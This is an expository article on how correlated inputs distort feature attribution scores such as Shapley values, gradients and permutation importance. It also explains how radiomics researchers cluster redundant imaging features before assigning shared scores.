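# Grouping Correlated Features Before Explaining a Model's Predictions

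## Attribution scores, correlated inputs and radiomic features

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's prediction by dividing the credit for it among the model's inputs. A doctor who receives a risk estimate, for example, can see how much of it came from the patient's age and how much from blood pressure. These scores are easiest to interpret when the inputs vary independently, which they rarely do in measured data. When two inputs carry almost the same information, the data don't show which one deserves the credit, and the scores can depend on chance differences in training. One remedy is to group overlapping inputs and score each group as a unit. Researchers in radiomics, a branch of medical imaging in which software takes hundreds of overlapping measurements from one scan, have long clustered their inputs this way, mainly to discard redundant ones before fitting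 a model.

### Models, features and attributions

Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, use "model" to mean a function $f$ that predicts a target from a set of measured features. A learning algorithm finds the function from past cases in which both the features and the target were recorded. Their running example uses 13 features of 270 patients, such as age, resting blood pressure and type of chest pain, to predict whether each patient has heart disease. The function may be a simple weighted sum or something much harder to interpret, such as a neural network or a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

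An attribution measures how much one input, or one group of inputs, contributed to a model's prediction or performance. Some attributions explain a single case. A random forest in Wright and colleagues' work predicted a 66% probability of heart disease for a patient held out of training. The number of major vessels contributed most to the prediction, the chest-pain type and an electrocardiogram reading lowered it, and the patient's age of 56 made little difference. Other attributions rank the features over a whole dataset, commonly by averaging the absolute values of the single-case scores across all patients. A feature can decide the prediction for a few unusual patients and still rank low.

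### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to share out the winnings of a cooperative game. Applied to a prediction, the features are the players. They arrive one at a time in random order, and each receives the change in the prediction that its arrival brings about. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the formula for feature $i$ among a set $N$ of $d$ features:

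$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $S$ is the set of features that arrived before $i$, and the fraction is the probability that exactly those features come first. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes anything gets zero, and the shares of two combined games are the sums of the separate shares. Computing the shares exactly takes $2^d$ evaluations of $v$, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so software samples the orders or exploits the structure of particular models.

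The term $v(S)$ is the value function, the rule for what the model would predict given only the features in $S$. A model needs all its inputs to produce an output, so the rule has to fill in the rest somehow. The marginal value function, also called interventional, draws the missing features from their overall distribution and ignores the known ones. The conditional value function, also called observational, draws them from their distribution given the known ones:

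$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of missing features. Suppose a patient's age is 70 and the maximum heart rate is missing. The marginal rule fills in heart rates from patients of every age, the conditional rule only from patients of about 70. The two rules agree in general only when the features are independent.

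A small example shows how much scores from the marginal and conditional rules can differ. Suppose a model returns its first input unchanged, $f(x)=x_1$, so $x_2$ has no effect on the prediction. Let the inputs be jointly normal with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.9, and let both equal 1 in the case being explained. The marginal rule gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. Under the conditional rule, knowing only $x_2$ raises the expected prediction from 0 to 0.9, because a high $x_2$ makes a high $x_1$ likely. So $x_2$ contributes 0.9 when it is added first and 0 when it is added second. Its score is the average, 0.45, and $x_1$ gets the remaining 0.55.

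*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) reports the same effect in real data. A linear model of five-year mortality was fitted to 25,535 people from a US health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Body mass index had a marginal Shapley value of zero but a conditional value above zero, because it is correlated with features the model uses. For any linear model, the marginal Shapley value reduces to $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, the feature's weight times its difference from the average. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), marginal values are much simpler to estimate, because conditional values require a distribution for the missing features given every possible set of known ones.

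### Gradients and permutation importance

The gradient score of a feature is the slope $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which measures how fast the output changes as that input moves slightly and the others stay fixed. Computing it takes a single backward pass through a neural network. The score can be close to zero even for a very important feature if the function is flat around the case being explained.

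Integrated gradients deals with flat spots by starting from a reference input, the baseline $x'$, and averaging the slope along the straight line from there to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, where $x'$ is a baseline the analyst chooses to represent the absence of each feature. The scores depend on this choice. For $f=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey show that a baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature a score of one half, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives $x_2$ a score of 1 and $x_1$ a score of 0.

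Permutation importance ranks features over a dataset. The analyst measures the model's error, shuffles one feature's values among the cases, and measures the error again without retraining. The increase in error is the feature's score. Leo Breiman introduced the method for random forests in 2001, but it works for any model.

### What radiomics measures

A radiomic analysis starts from a scan on which a person or a program has outlined a region, usually a tumour. Software turns the outlined region into a row of numbers, called features. Neha and Shukla (2026), in *Radiomics in Medical Imaging*, sort these into shape features such as volume and sphericity, intensity features such as the mean and variance of the brightness values, texture features, and features recomputed after filtering the image. Texture features describe which brightness values occur next to each other. One of them, contrast,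 is $\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2P(i,j)$, where $P(i,j)$ is the share of neighbouring pairs with grey levels $i$ and $j$, so contrast is high for a patchy tumour and low for a uniform one.

Radiomic feature sets can be large, and many of their features are near-copies of each other. *Explainable MRI radiomics identifies a PTEN-associated imaging phenotype in adult gliomas*, a study of brain tumours, started with 3,669 features before filtering. Noortman, Vriens and colleagues (2025), in *Multicollinearity and redundancy of the PET radiomic feature set*, took 105 features per tumour from positron emission tomography (PET) scans, 73 of them texture features. They compared five groups of patients, each with a different kind of tumour, and 72 of the 105 features had a rank correlation above 0.9 with at least one other feature in every group. Kalpathy-Cramer, Mamomov and colleagues (2016), in *Radiomics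 of Lung Nodules*, pooled 830 lung nodule features contributed by seven institutions. When they linked every pair correlated at 0.75 or more, the features formed only 75 separate sets.

Some of the overlap comes from the definitions. Total lesion glycolysis, a standard PET measure, is the mean uptake of the tracer multiplied by the tumour's volume, so it almost inevitably correlates with both. Other overlaps took time to notice. Noortman and colleagues describe an early signature of four radiomic features that was associated with patients' survival. Later researchers found that three of the four correlated strongly with tumour volume, and that volume alone performed about as well as the signature.

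Attribution is already used on such data. The glioma study cut its pool to 363 features by filtering out redundant ones, fitted a linear model to a selection of these, and multiplied each feature's standardized value by its weight. That product is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model, so the scores reflect how the fitting procedure divided weight among the features.

### Dependence, correlation, redundancy and interaction

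Dependence is any statistical relation between inputs, meaning that knowing the value of one changes what to expect of another. For example, if $x$ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 and a second feature equals $x^2$, then $x$ completely determines the second feature.

Correlation is the part of dependence that a straight line (Pearson's coefficient) or a steadily rising or falling curve (Spearman's) can capture. In the heart disease data, older patients tend to reach lower maximum heart rates, and either coefficient would detect this. For $x$ and $x^2$, both coefficients are zero because the falling half of the curve cancels the rising half.

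Redundancy means that several inputs carry the same information. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts house prices from longitude, latitude and distance to the ocean. Distance to the ocean predicts prices well by itself, but it is unnecessary when both coordinates are available. Neither coordinate alone would replace it, so features can be redundant without any two of them being strongly correlated.

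Interaction is a property of the model. Two inputs interact when the effect of one on the output depends on the value of the other. König and colleagues define interaction as whatever a sum of separate functions, $g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2)$, cannot express. Longitude and latitude interact in the house-price model because moving a kilometre east can raise the predicted price in one part of town and lower it in another. The product $x_1x_2$ is an interaction even if the two inputs are independent.

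Scores based on predictive power can fail to distinguish interaction from dependence. König and colleagues compare $Y=X_1+X_2$, with independent inputs, with $Y=X_1+X_2+\sqrt6\,X_1X_2$, with inputs correlated at 0.5. In both cases, each input alone explains half the variance of $Y$ and the pair explains all of it. In the second case, the interaction adds exactly as much joint predictive power as the overlap between the inputs removes. Any importance score computed from these explained shares is therefore the same in both cases.

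### Four tests of a repair

Grouping correlated features can fix some problems with attribution scores but not others. Four tests cover the main criticisms of these scores.

An attribution score should not depend on how credit is divided among near-identical features. If two texture features are almost identical, a linear model with weights 2 and 0 on them predicts nearly the same as one with weights 1 and 1, yet the features' marginal Shapley values differ sharply between the models. The fitting method often determines how the weight is divided. Chen and colleagues point out that the lasso, a regression method that pushes many weights to exactly zero, tends to pick a few features from a correlated set, while the related elastic net spreads the weight across them. The pair's total score is nearly the same either way, which is the basic reason for scoring correlated features as a group.

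An attribution score should stay stable when the same kind of model is retrained with a different random seed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports unstable rankings of individual features in 68% of 77 public datasets. It also proves that no ranking of collinear features can be at once faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it puts every feature in order. A ranking of groups doesn't order the features inside each group, so the theorem doesn't rule out a stable one. Stability is harder to achieve if the groups are themselves strongly correlated; the proof assumes that features in different groups are independent.

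An attribution score should not depend on off-distribution inputs, which are combinations of values that do not occur in real data. *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) describes a model whose inputs include gender and pregnancy status. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women, and the model's output for a pregnant man is extrapolation because no training case resembles him. Marginal Shapley values have the same weakness. If $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data, computing them still involves evaluating the model at points such as (1, 0). Moving the features in a group together keeps combinations within the group realistic, but it does not prevent unrealistic combinations across groups.

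An attribution score should describe something real, and the analyst has to say what. Chen and colleagues distinguish attributions that are true to the model from attributions that are true to the data, and tested each kind. In the first experiment, they ranked each loan applicant's features by marginal or conditional Shapley values, then set the features to their averages one after another in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster under the marginal ranking, because it credits only features the model uses. In the second, they used real gene expression data from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) similarly distinguishes an engineer, who cares which genes the model uses, from a scientist, who considers correlated genes equally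 important if they carry the same information about a disease.

A stable result still needs this last test. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) observe in *Null importance* that a conclusion can be perfectly stable and still concern the wrong kind of relevance. They ask what a score of zero would mean. For a cluster of size-related radiomic features, it might mean that the model's output does not depend on tumour size, that size adds no information about survival once the other features are known, or that a change in size would not alter survival. The first is a fact about the fitted function, the second is a fact about the patients, and the third is a causal claim. The causal claim requires assumptions about how the data arose, and Sarpong and Commey remark that researchers rarely state them.

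## How correlated inputs distort attribution scores

Correlated inputs cause several problems for attribution, and fixing one may not fix the others. For example, averaging scores across many retrained models can stabilize a ranking that changes between training runs, but each score may still depend on predictions for tumours that could not exist. It helps to find out which problem a dataset has before grouping its features.

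### Credit divided between near-copies

Take a model with three standardized features: a tumour's volume, its surface area and a texture measure. Volume and surface are near-copies of each other, and texture is independent of both. One patient has a value of 1.5 for volume, 1.5 for surface and 2 for texture. Two training runs produce two models:

$$f_A=2\,x_{\text{vol}}+x_{\text{tex}},\qquad f_B=x_{\text{vol}}+x_{\text{surf}}+x_{\text{tex}}$$

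Both models predict 5 for this patient, and they nearly agree on everyone else, because surface and volume are strongly correlated. Every feature has an average of zero, so its marginal Shapley value is its weight times its value. The scores for volume, surface and texture are therefore 3, 0 and 2 in model A, and 1.5, 1.5 and 2 in model B. The top feature changes from volume in model A to texture in model B, although texture has the same score in both.

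| Score (volume, surface, texture) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley value | 3, 0, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 2 |
| Gradient times input | 3, 0, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 2 |
| Plain gradient | 2, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Permutation importance | 8, 0, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 1.5, 1.5, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 2 |

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value. The slopes of a linear model are its weights, so the result equals the marginal Shapley value, as does integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. Permutation importance exaggerates the difference between models A and B. Hooker and Mentch show that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected score is proportional to the square of the weight. For a standardized feature, it is $2\beta^2$ per patient. The combined score of volume and surface falls from 8 in model A to 4 in model B, while their combined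 marginal Shapley value is 3 in both.

The shares can also be negative. If the copies are close enough, a model with weights of 12 on volume, −10 on surface and 1 on texture predicts about the same as the other two models. Its marginal scores are 18, −15 and 2, from which a reader might conclude that a large surface strongly lowers the prediction. Penalties on large weights make such models less likely, but an unpenalized fit to two nearly identical columns can produce them.

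Conditional Shapley values avoid this problem. Either volume or surface alone predicts the pair's whole contribution of 3, so each gets half, however training divided the weight between them. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) traces the equal split to Shapley's symmetry condition, which requires equal credit for features that are identically informative about the prediction.

However, the scores now depend on how many copies of a feature the analyst includes. With a third near-copy, such as the tumour's diameter, each size feature gets 1. With ten size features, each gets 0.3, and texture looks dominant at 2. Chen and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their mortality model, where adding body mass index, which the model did not use, to the explanation lowered the importance of the other features. A radiomics package that computes many measures of size and few of texture would push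 size down the ranking for no medical reason.

Divided credit is fairly easy to recognise with marginal Shapley values, because the scores of two correlated features vary from one model to another, often in opposite directions, while their sum stays nearly the same.

### Credit to inputs the model ignores

The equal split has another consequence: in model A, surface gets a conditional score of 1.5 even though the model never uses it. The earlier example of $f(x)=x_1$, with two standard normal inputs, can be worked out for any correlation $\rho$. The conditional value function gives

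$$v(\varnothing)=0,\quad v(\{1\})=x_1,\quad v(\{2\})=\mathbb{E}[X_1\mid X_2=x_2]=\rho x_2,\quad v(\{1,2\})=x_1.$$

Averaging over the two orders of arrival gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\,x_1+\tfrac12\,(x_1-\rho x_2)=x_1-\frac{\rho x_2}{2},\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\,\rho x_2+\tfrac12\,(x_1-x_1)=\frac{\rho x_2}{2}.$$

With $\rho=0.9$ and both inputs equal to 1, the scores are 0.55 for $x_1$ and 0.45 for $x_2$. If $x_1=0.2$ and $x_2=1$, the model returns 0.2, which is above average entirely because of $x_1$, yet $x_1$ scores −0.25 and $x_2$ scores 0.45. These scores are wrong as a description of what the function does with its inputs, although they make sense as an account of information. Someone who knew only $x_2$ would expect a prediction of 0.9, and learning $x_1$ would lower that expectation.

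Researchers disagree about whether to call this an error. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that it is. They were responding to SHAP, a widely used method and software package for Shapley values, whose creators had defined the scores with conditional expectations but used marginal ones as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal expectations are the right definition.

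The argument for the marginal rule distinguishes a property of the patient from the number that someone enters into the program. The entered numbers cause the program's output regardless of how the real properties influence each other, so the argument needs no assumptions about those influences. To find the effect of one entered number, an analyst sets it by hand and lets the others vary as they usually do. Setting it by hand gives no information about the others, so they keep their overall distribution, as the marginal rule requires.

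Under the conditional rule, a feature the model doesn't use can still receive credit, even though Shapley's conditions give zero to a player who never changes anything. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) explains that this guarantee applies to the value function $v$, which under this rule depends on the data as well as on the model $f$. A feature can therefore have no effect on $f$ and still change $v$. In the paper's linear model of diabetes, seven of the ten variables had no effect on $f$.

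Supporters of the conditional rule still defend it. According to *shapr* (2025), a paper on a software package for conditional values, ignoring strong dependence between features is known to give misleading conclusions. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and does not consider the marginal one.

Credit for an unused feature can also be useful. Suppose a lender removes a protected attribute from its model, but the remaining features partly reveal it. The attribute's marginal score is zero by construction, but its conditional score can reveal the model's indirect reliance on the attribute. Chen and colleagues describe this use but add that an ordinary correlation analysis would also reveal that reliance.

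Chen and colleagues distinguish scores that are true to the model from scores that are true to the data, so the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the application. When they replaced the lasso with an elastic net in their gene experiment, the marginal scores recovered more of the genes behind the simulated drug response. These scores worked about as well as conditional scores on the lasso and took seconds to calculate rather than six hours. Even an analyst interested in the data can therefore use marginal scores, by choosing a model that spreads credit across correlated features.

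"True to the data" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to association or causation. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out that conditional scores are the same whether one feature causes the other, both share a cause, or each influences the other. Its causal version instead uses the distribution the remaining features would have if someone set a feature's value in the world. For $f(x)=x_1$, the unused $x_2$ keeps its score of $\rho x_2/2$ if the correlation arises entirely because $x_2$ causes $x_1$. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, or a third factor causes both, setting $x_2$ does not change $x_1$, so $x_2$ scores zero, as under the marginal rule.

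*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes more broadly that such scores fail their purpose except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. That seems too strong for a linear model, where the marginal score is a feature's weight times its deviation from the mean. The criticism is fair when an analysis reports Shapley values without naming the value function, because readers can't tell whether a high score means that the model uses the feature. Changing only that feature across many patients will usually show whether the output responds to it.

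### Predictions for inputs that do not occur

The marginal rule describes what the model does, but partly on inputs for which nobody would use it. To score volume for the patient above, the calculation keeps the volume of 1.5 and fills in surface areas from other patients, some of whom have small tumours. No solid has less surface area than a sphere of the same volume, so some of these combinations are geometrically impossible. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the example of shuffling a dataset and getting retired children.

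The harm this does depends on the model. A linear model applies the same formula to every input, so its predictions stay orderly even for impossible tumours. Hooker and Mentch tested more flexible models on simulated data with ten features, where only the first two were correlated, with a correlation of 0.9. The true response was a weighted sum in which the first five features all had a weight of 1. Permutation importance should have ranked those five equally, and with a linear model it did. With random forests and neural networks, the two correlated features ranked above the other three, and frequently above a feature whose true weight was 1.2.

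A smaller simulation by the same researchers shows where the extra importance comes from. They trained random forests on 200 points in which the response depended only on $x_1$, while $x_2$ was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. Where there were data, the forest's predictions depended mostly on $x_1$. In the empty corner with a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$, each tree reused an average from one end of the data or the other, depending on where its splits fell. Shuffling $x_2$ moved many points into such corners and changed their predictions, so the irrelevant feature looked important. Larger samples removed the exaggeration when the correlation was weak.

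Gradient methods can also measure a model's response to unrealistic changes in its inputs, even though they do not shuffle feature values. The gradient for volume measures the effect of increasing a tumour's volume while its surface area stays fixed, a change that few real tumours undergo. The training data barely constrain the model's behaviour in that direction, so the gradient may reflect the model's initial weights or the penalty on them.

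Integrated gradients also evaluates the model at points between the baseline and the patient's values. A spherical tumour with twice the radius of another has eight times the volume and four times the surface area. Halfway along a straight path from a baseline of zero to the larger tumour, the volume is four times the smaller tumour's and the surface area is twice as large. No tumour could have these values, because even a sphere, the shape with the least surface area for its volume, would need about 2.5 times the smaller tumour's surface area. Every other point strictly between the two ends is impossible for the same reason. Standardizing the features doesn't help, because it leaves straight lines straight. The path would stay among realistic values if the two features were related by a straight line that passed through the baseline. Sarpong and Commey list alternatives to the straight path,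 including paths that adapt to the model and paths supplied by a generative model of the data.

The conditional rule avoids impossible inputs in principle, but it needs a good estimate of how the features depend on each other. An analyst can check whether a marginal or permutation score relies on impossible inputs by plotting the filled-in points over the real ones. The score may also be relying on them if a correlated feature ranks much higher in a forest or a neural network than in a linear model that predicts equally well, though the flexible model may instead have found a real nonlinear effect.

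### Rankings that change on retraining

Models A and B came from two imagined training runs. Such reversals are why no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, according to a theorem by Caraker and colleagues. A ranking is faithful if a feature with a higher score in a model always ranks above one with a lower score, and stable if it stays the same for every model that training might produce.

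The theorem's only premise is the Rashomon property: for any two features in the same correlated group, training can produce one model in which the first feature scores higher and another in which the second does. A complete ranking must order volume and surface, so suppose it puts volume first. A stable ranking must keep that order for every model. But surface scores higher in some model, and a faithful ranking must put surface first for that model, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

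Caraker and colleagues argue from symmetry that if swapping two features leaves the data distribution unchanged, and the learning method has no built-in preference, every model that favours one feature has an equally accurate mirror image that favours the other. Real features are rarely so interchangeable, and high correlation leads to reversals in their importance ranking when they are also about equally important. In a breast cancer dataset, two size measures with a correlation of 0.98 changed order in 48% of comparisons between retrained models, while another pair, correlated at 0.82 but different in importance, did so in only 2%. In a set of loan records, applicants' age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86 but never changed order, because age contributed about three times as much.

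The mathematical setting also assumes that all features in a group are equally correlated with each other and that groups are independent. The contradiction uses only two features from one group, so it doesn't depend on independence between groups. Independence does matter for the claim that a ranking of whole groups can stay stable. The formal argument for that claim assumes that when a different feature becomes dominant in one group, the scores in other groups don't change. Caraker and colleagues say that interactions between groups can violate this assumption. Radiomic groups are unlikely to be independent, since many texture features vary with tumour volume.

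For boosted trees, the theory also predicts how unequal the scores within a group become. Boosting builds trees in sequence, and each tree corrects the errors that the earlier ones left. If the first split uses volume, that split takes up the signal that volume shares with surface, and only a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of surface's variance remains useful. On the further assumption that a feature's score is proportional to the number of splits that use it, the ratio between the favoured feature's score and the other's is

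$$\frac{\phi_{\text{first}}}{\phi_{\text{other}}}=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

or about 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9. The measured ratios of split counts at that correlation were much lower, from 1.3 for trees three levels deep to 2.5 for trees ten levels deep. Part of the reason is that a single split captures only some of a feature's signal. Allowing for this brings the prediction to about 1.95 for trees with one split, close to the measured 1.99, but the correction fails for the deepest trees. The formula is at best a guide to the order of magnitude. The theory gives an infinite ratio for the lasso, which keeps one feature and drops its copies, and a ratio that approaches 1 for random forests, whose trees do not build on each other's errors.

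Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if, for any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models ranked the two features in the less common order. Fifty-two datasets (68%) met this definition. One pair was enough, so datasets with many features qualified easily. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. Most of the datasets therefore had at least one unreliable comparison, but most comparisons could still be reliable.

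The theorem extends to conditional Shapley values when the correlated features have equal effects and symmetric causal positions. A short calculation shows what happens in a linear model. If two standardized features have weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ and the same value $x$, and no other feature is correlated with them, the difference between their conditional scores is

$$\phi_1-\phi_2=(\beta_1-\beta_2)(1-\rho)\,x.$$

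At a correlation of 0.9, the gap between the two features' scores is a tenth of its size under the marginal rule, but it has the same sign. The features therefore still swap ranks whenever the order of their weights flips. Counting reversed rankings doesn't distinguish these small changes from the large swings under the marginal rule, so it helps to compare the scores as well as the order.

Attribution scores can vary even when the model stays the same. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated this variation from the effect of retraining. They first retrained the model with the explanation settings fixed, then kept the model and changed the 100 background cases that SHAP used to fill in missing features. In one example, two explanations of the same loan decision by the same model shared none of their top three features. Retraining generally caused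 more disagreement than changing the background cases on small datasets, and less on large ones.

The breast cancer data, with 569 cases, fit that pattern. Caraker and colleagues found that 87% of feature pairs were unstable across retrained neural networks, compared with 11% when they kept one network and resampled the background. The choice of patients also matters. With boosted trees, 162 of 435 pairs were unstable when every run had its own training and test split, compared with 102 when the split stayed the same. Radiomic datasets are often small, so retraining is probably the larger source of instability there. Rerunning the explanation on one fixed model, and then retraining while scoring the same patients each time, would test this.

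### Inputs that help only by removing noise

A feature can get a high and stable score even if it can't predict the target on its own. Suppose a PET scan gives a reading for a tumour, $x_1=z+\eta$, where $z$ is the tumour's true uptake of the tracer and $\eta$ is an error in the scanner's calibration. A second reading, from healthy tissue with the same uptake in every patient, shows only the error, $x_2=\eta$. If the target is $z$, the best model is $x_1-x_2$, which equals $z$ exactly. This model gives $x_2$ a weight of −1, although $x_2$ is independent of the target. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

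In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) took this construction from a 2014 paper by Stefan Haufe and colleagues and worked out how common attribution methods score its inputs. Gradients, integrated gradients, permutation importance and both kinds of Shapley value all give the suppressor a non-zero score when the two inputs are correlated. The suppressor's weight can even be larger in magnitude than the other input's. For example, if the calibration error in the second reading is a third of its size in the first, the best weights are 1 for the first reading and −3 for the second.

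Conditional Shapley values reduce the suppressor's score without removing it. Let $z$ and $\eta$ be independent standard normal variables, and take a patient with $z=1$ and $\eta=2$, so that the readings are $x_1=z+\eta=3$ and $x_2=\eta=2$. The marginal scores are 3 and −2. Under the conditional rule, $x_2$ contributes nothing when it is added first, because it carries no information about $z$. When it is added second, it corrects the estimate based on $x_1$ alone from 1.5 to 1, a contribution of −0.5. Its score is the average, −0.25, and $x_1$ gets 1.25. A rule meant to be true to the data thus gives a nonzero score to a feature that has no association with the target.

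Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how misleading this can be. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, and the glucose reading is

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate eaten in grams, $Y$ is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast has no effect on diabetes, which 15% of patients have. Now consider a reading of 125. After a breakfast with 20 grams of carbohydrate, the probability of diabetes is about 96%. After one with 100 grams it is below 0.01%, because the breakfast accounts for the whole reading. Carbohydrate therefore gets a negative score when it is high, and a reader could conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Nothing in the scores rules that out. It takes knowledge of what causes the glucose reading.

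Whether the score itself is wrong again depends on the question being asked. Wilming and colleagues adopt a tentative definition under which a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target, and by that definition any credit to a suppressor is an error. But the model uses the second PET reading and would predict much worse without it, so a score of zero would misdescribe the model. It would be a mistake, however, to treat the reading as a sign of disease or as something to act on. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that changing a suppressor can alter the model's output without affecting the real-world target.

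Scores that consider one feature at a time avoid crediting suppressors. Haufe and colleagues proposed one such score for linear models, the covariance between each input and the model's output, which is zero for $x_2$. Martin and Haufe object that these scores miss information that exists only in combinations of features. If two inputs are independent coin tosses scored as 1 or −1 and the target is their product, the two inputs together determine the target, but neither helps predict it alone.

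Three traits roughly identify a suppressor. It has a large score, it has little association with the target by itself, and it improves an additive model by cancelling part of another feature. The coin tosses share the first two traits but would be useless in an additive model. It is uncertain how often suppressors matter in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found in simulations that SHAP and permutation importance were among the methods that failed to reject suppressors, but it describes their effect on real explanations as hard to estimate.

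Removing redundant features by correlation is particularly risky when the data contain suppressors. If the calibration error in the PET example has twice the standard deviation of the true uptake, the two readings have a correlation of 0.89, and a filter with a threshold of 0.85 would keep only one of them. Together the two readings explain all of the variance in the target, but the tumour reading alone explains 20% and the other reading alone explains none.

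## How radiomics groups redundant features

An analyst has to decide which features overlap before giving them a shared attribution score. Radiomics researchers have a standard procedure for this. They standardize the features, measure the correlation between every pair, and convert the correlations into distances. Then they join the closest features step by step into a tree and cut the tree into clusters. Some researchers also test the clusters on new patients and name them. Some of the usual settings are better suited to discarding features than to giving them a shared score.

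### From a table of measurements to a tree

The data form a table with one row per patient and one column per feature. Several teams begin by removing features they cannot measure reliably. *Combining Multiple Magnetic Resonance Imaging Sequences Provides Independent Reproducible Radiomics Features* (Lecler, Duron and colleagues, 2019) examined the tear glands of 37 patients on six kinds of MRI scan. Two readers outlined the glands, one of them twice, and the researchers kept only the 145 of 510 features whose values agreed closely between outlines. These fell into 51 clusters. When the researchers relaxed the requirement, the extra features formed new clusters instead of joining existing ones. Noise may explain part of this, because a badly measured copy of a feature correlates only weakly with the original and so looks like new information.

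Standardizing a feature means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a volume in cubic millimetres and a sphericity between 0 and 1 end up on the same scale. *Deep learning analysis of MRI to assess rectal cancer treatment* describes this step for 416 features that had passed filters for reliability and redundancy. Pearson's correlation does not depend on scale, so standardizing does not change it, but it gives the distance in the next step a simple meaning. For two standardized features $x$ and $y$ with correlation $r$, measured on $n$ patients,

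$$\sum_{p=1}^{n}(x_p-y_p)^2=2n(1-r).$$

The quantity $1-r$ is therefore proportional to the squared Euclidean distance between the two columns. It is 0 for perfect copies, 1 for uncorrelated features and 2 for exact opposites.

Hierarchical clustering starts with each feature in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two closest clusters until only one is left. The joins form a tree, in which the height of each join is the distance between the two clusters, measured here as one minus their average correlation. Suppose volume and surface area have a correlation of 0.97, two texture features, contrast and entropy, have a correlation of 0.85, and the four correlations between a size feature and a texture feature average 0.4. Volume and surface area join at a height of 0.03, contrast and entropy at 0.15, and the two pairs at 0.6. Cutting the tree at any height between 0.15 and 0.6 gives a size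 cluster and a texture cluster.

The last join used average linkage, which takes the average distance between members of the two clusters. Single linkage uses the distance between the two closest members, and complete linkage uses the distance between the two farthest. Ward linkage joins the two clusters whose union adds least to the total squared distance between the features and the centres of their clusters. It assumes squared Euclidean distances, which $1-r$ provides.

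### Choosing the number of clusters

The simplest way to get clusters from the tree is to cut it at a fixed height. The kidney-tumour study *Beyond Gate Weights* (2026) uses average linkage on $1-|r|$ and cuts at 0.2, so two clusters merge only if the mean $|r|$ between their members is at least 0.8. Together with earlier filters, this reduced 386 features to 73, one from each cluster.

Another approach is to look for the number of clusters that gives the most repeatable result. Monti, Tamayo and colleagues (2003), in *Consensus Clustering*, developed it for gene expression data. Their method repeats the clustering hundreds of times, each time on a random 80% of the items, and records how often each pair of items ends up together:

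$$M(i,j)=\frac{\text{runs that put } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the same cluster}}{\text{runs that include both } i \text{ and } j}$$

If the clusters are perfectly stable, every entry of this consensus matrix is 0 or 1. A cluster's consensus is the average entry over all pairs of its members, and it measures how reliably they stay together.

To choose the number of clusters $K$, the analyst computes a matrix for each candidate and plots the share of entries below each value from 0 to 1. While $K$ is too small, splitting a cluster separates items that belong apart, which adds zeros to the matrix and increases the area under the curve. Once $K$ passes the true number, further splits fall in different places on different runs and produce fractions instead of zeros, so the area hardly grows. The analyst picks the largest $K$ that clearly increased the area.

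In radiomics the items being clustered are features, so drawing 80% of the items leaves out some features but keeps every patient. In a small study, an unlucky selection of patients is the greater risk. The method can also resample patients, which is the more relevant test for clusters of features.

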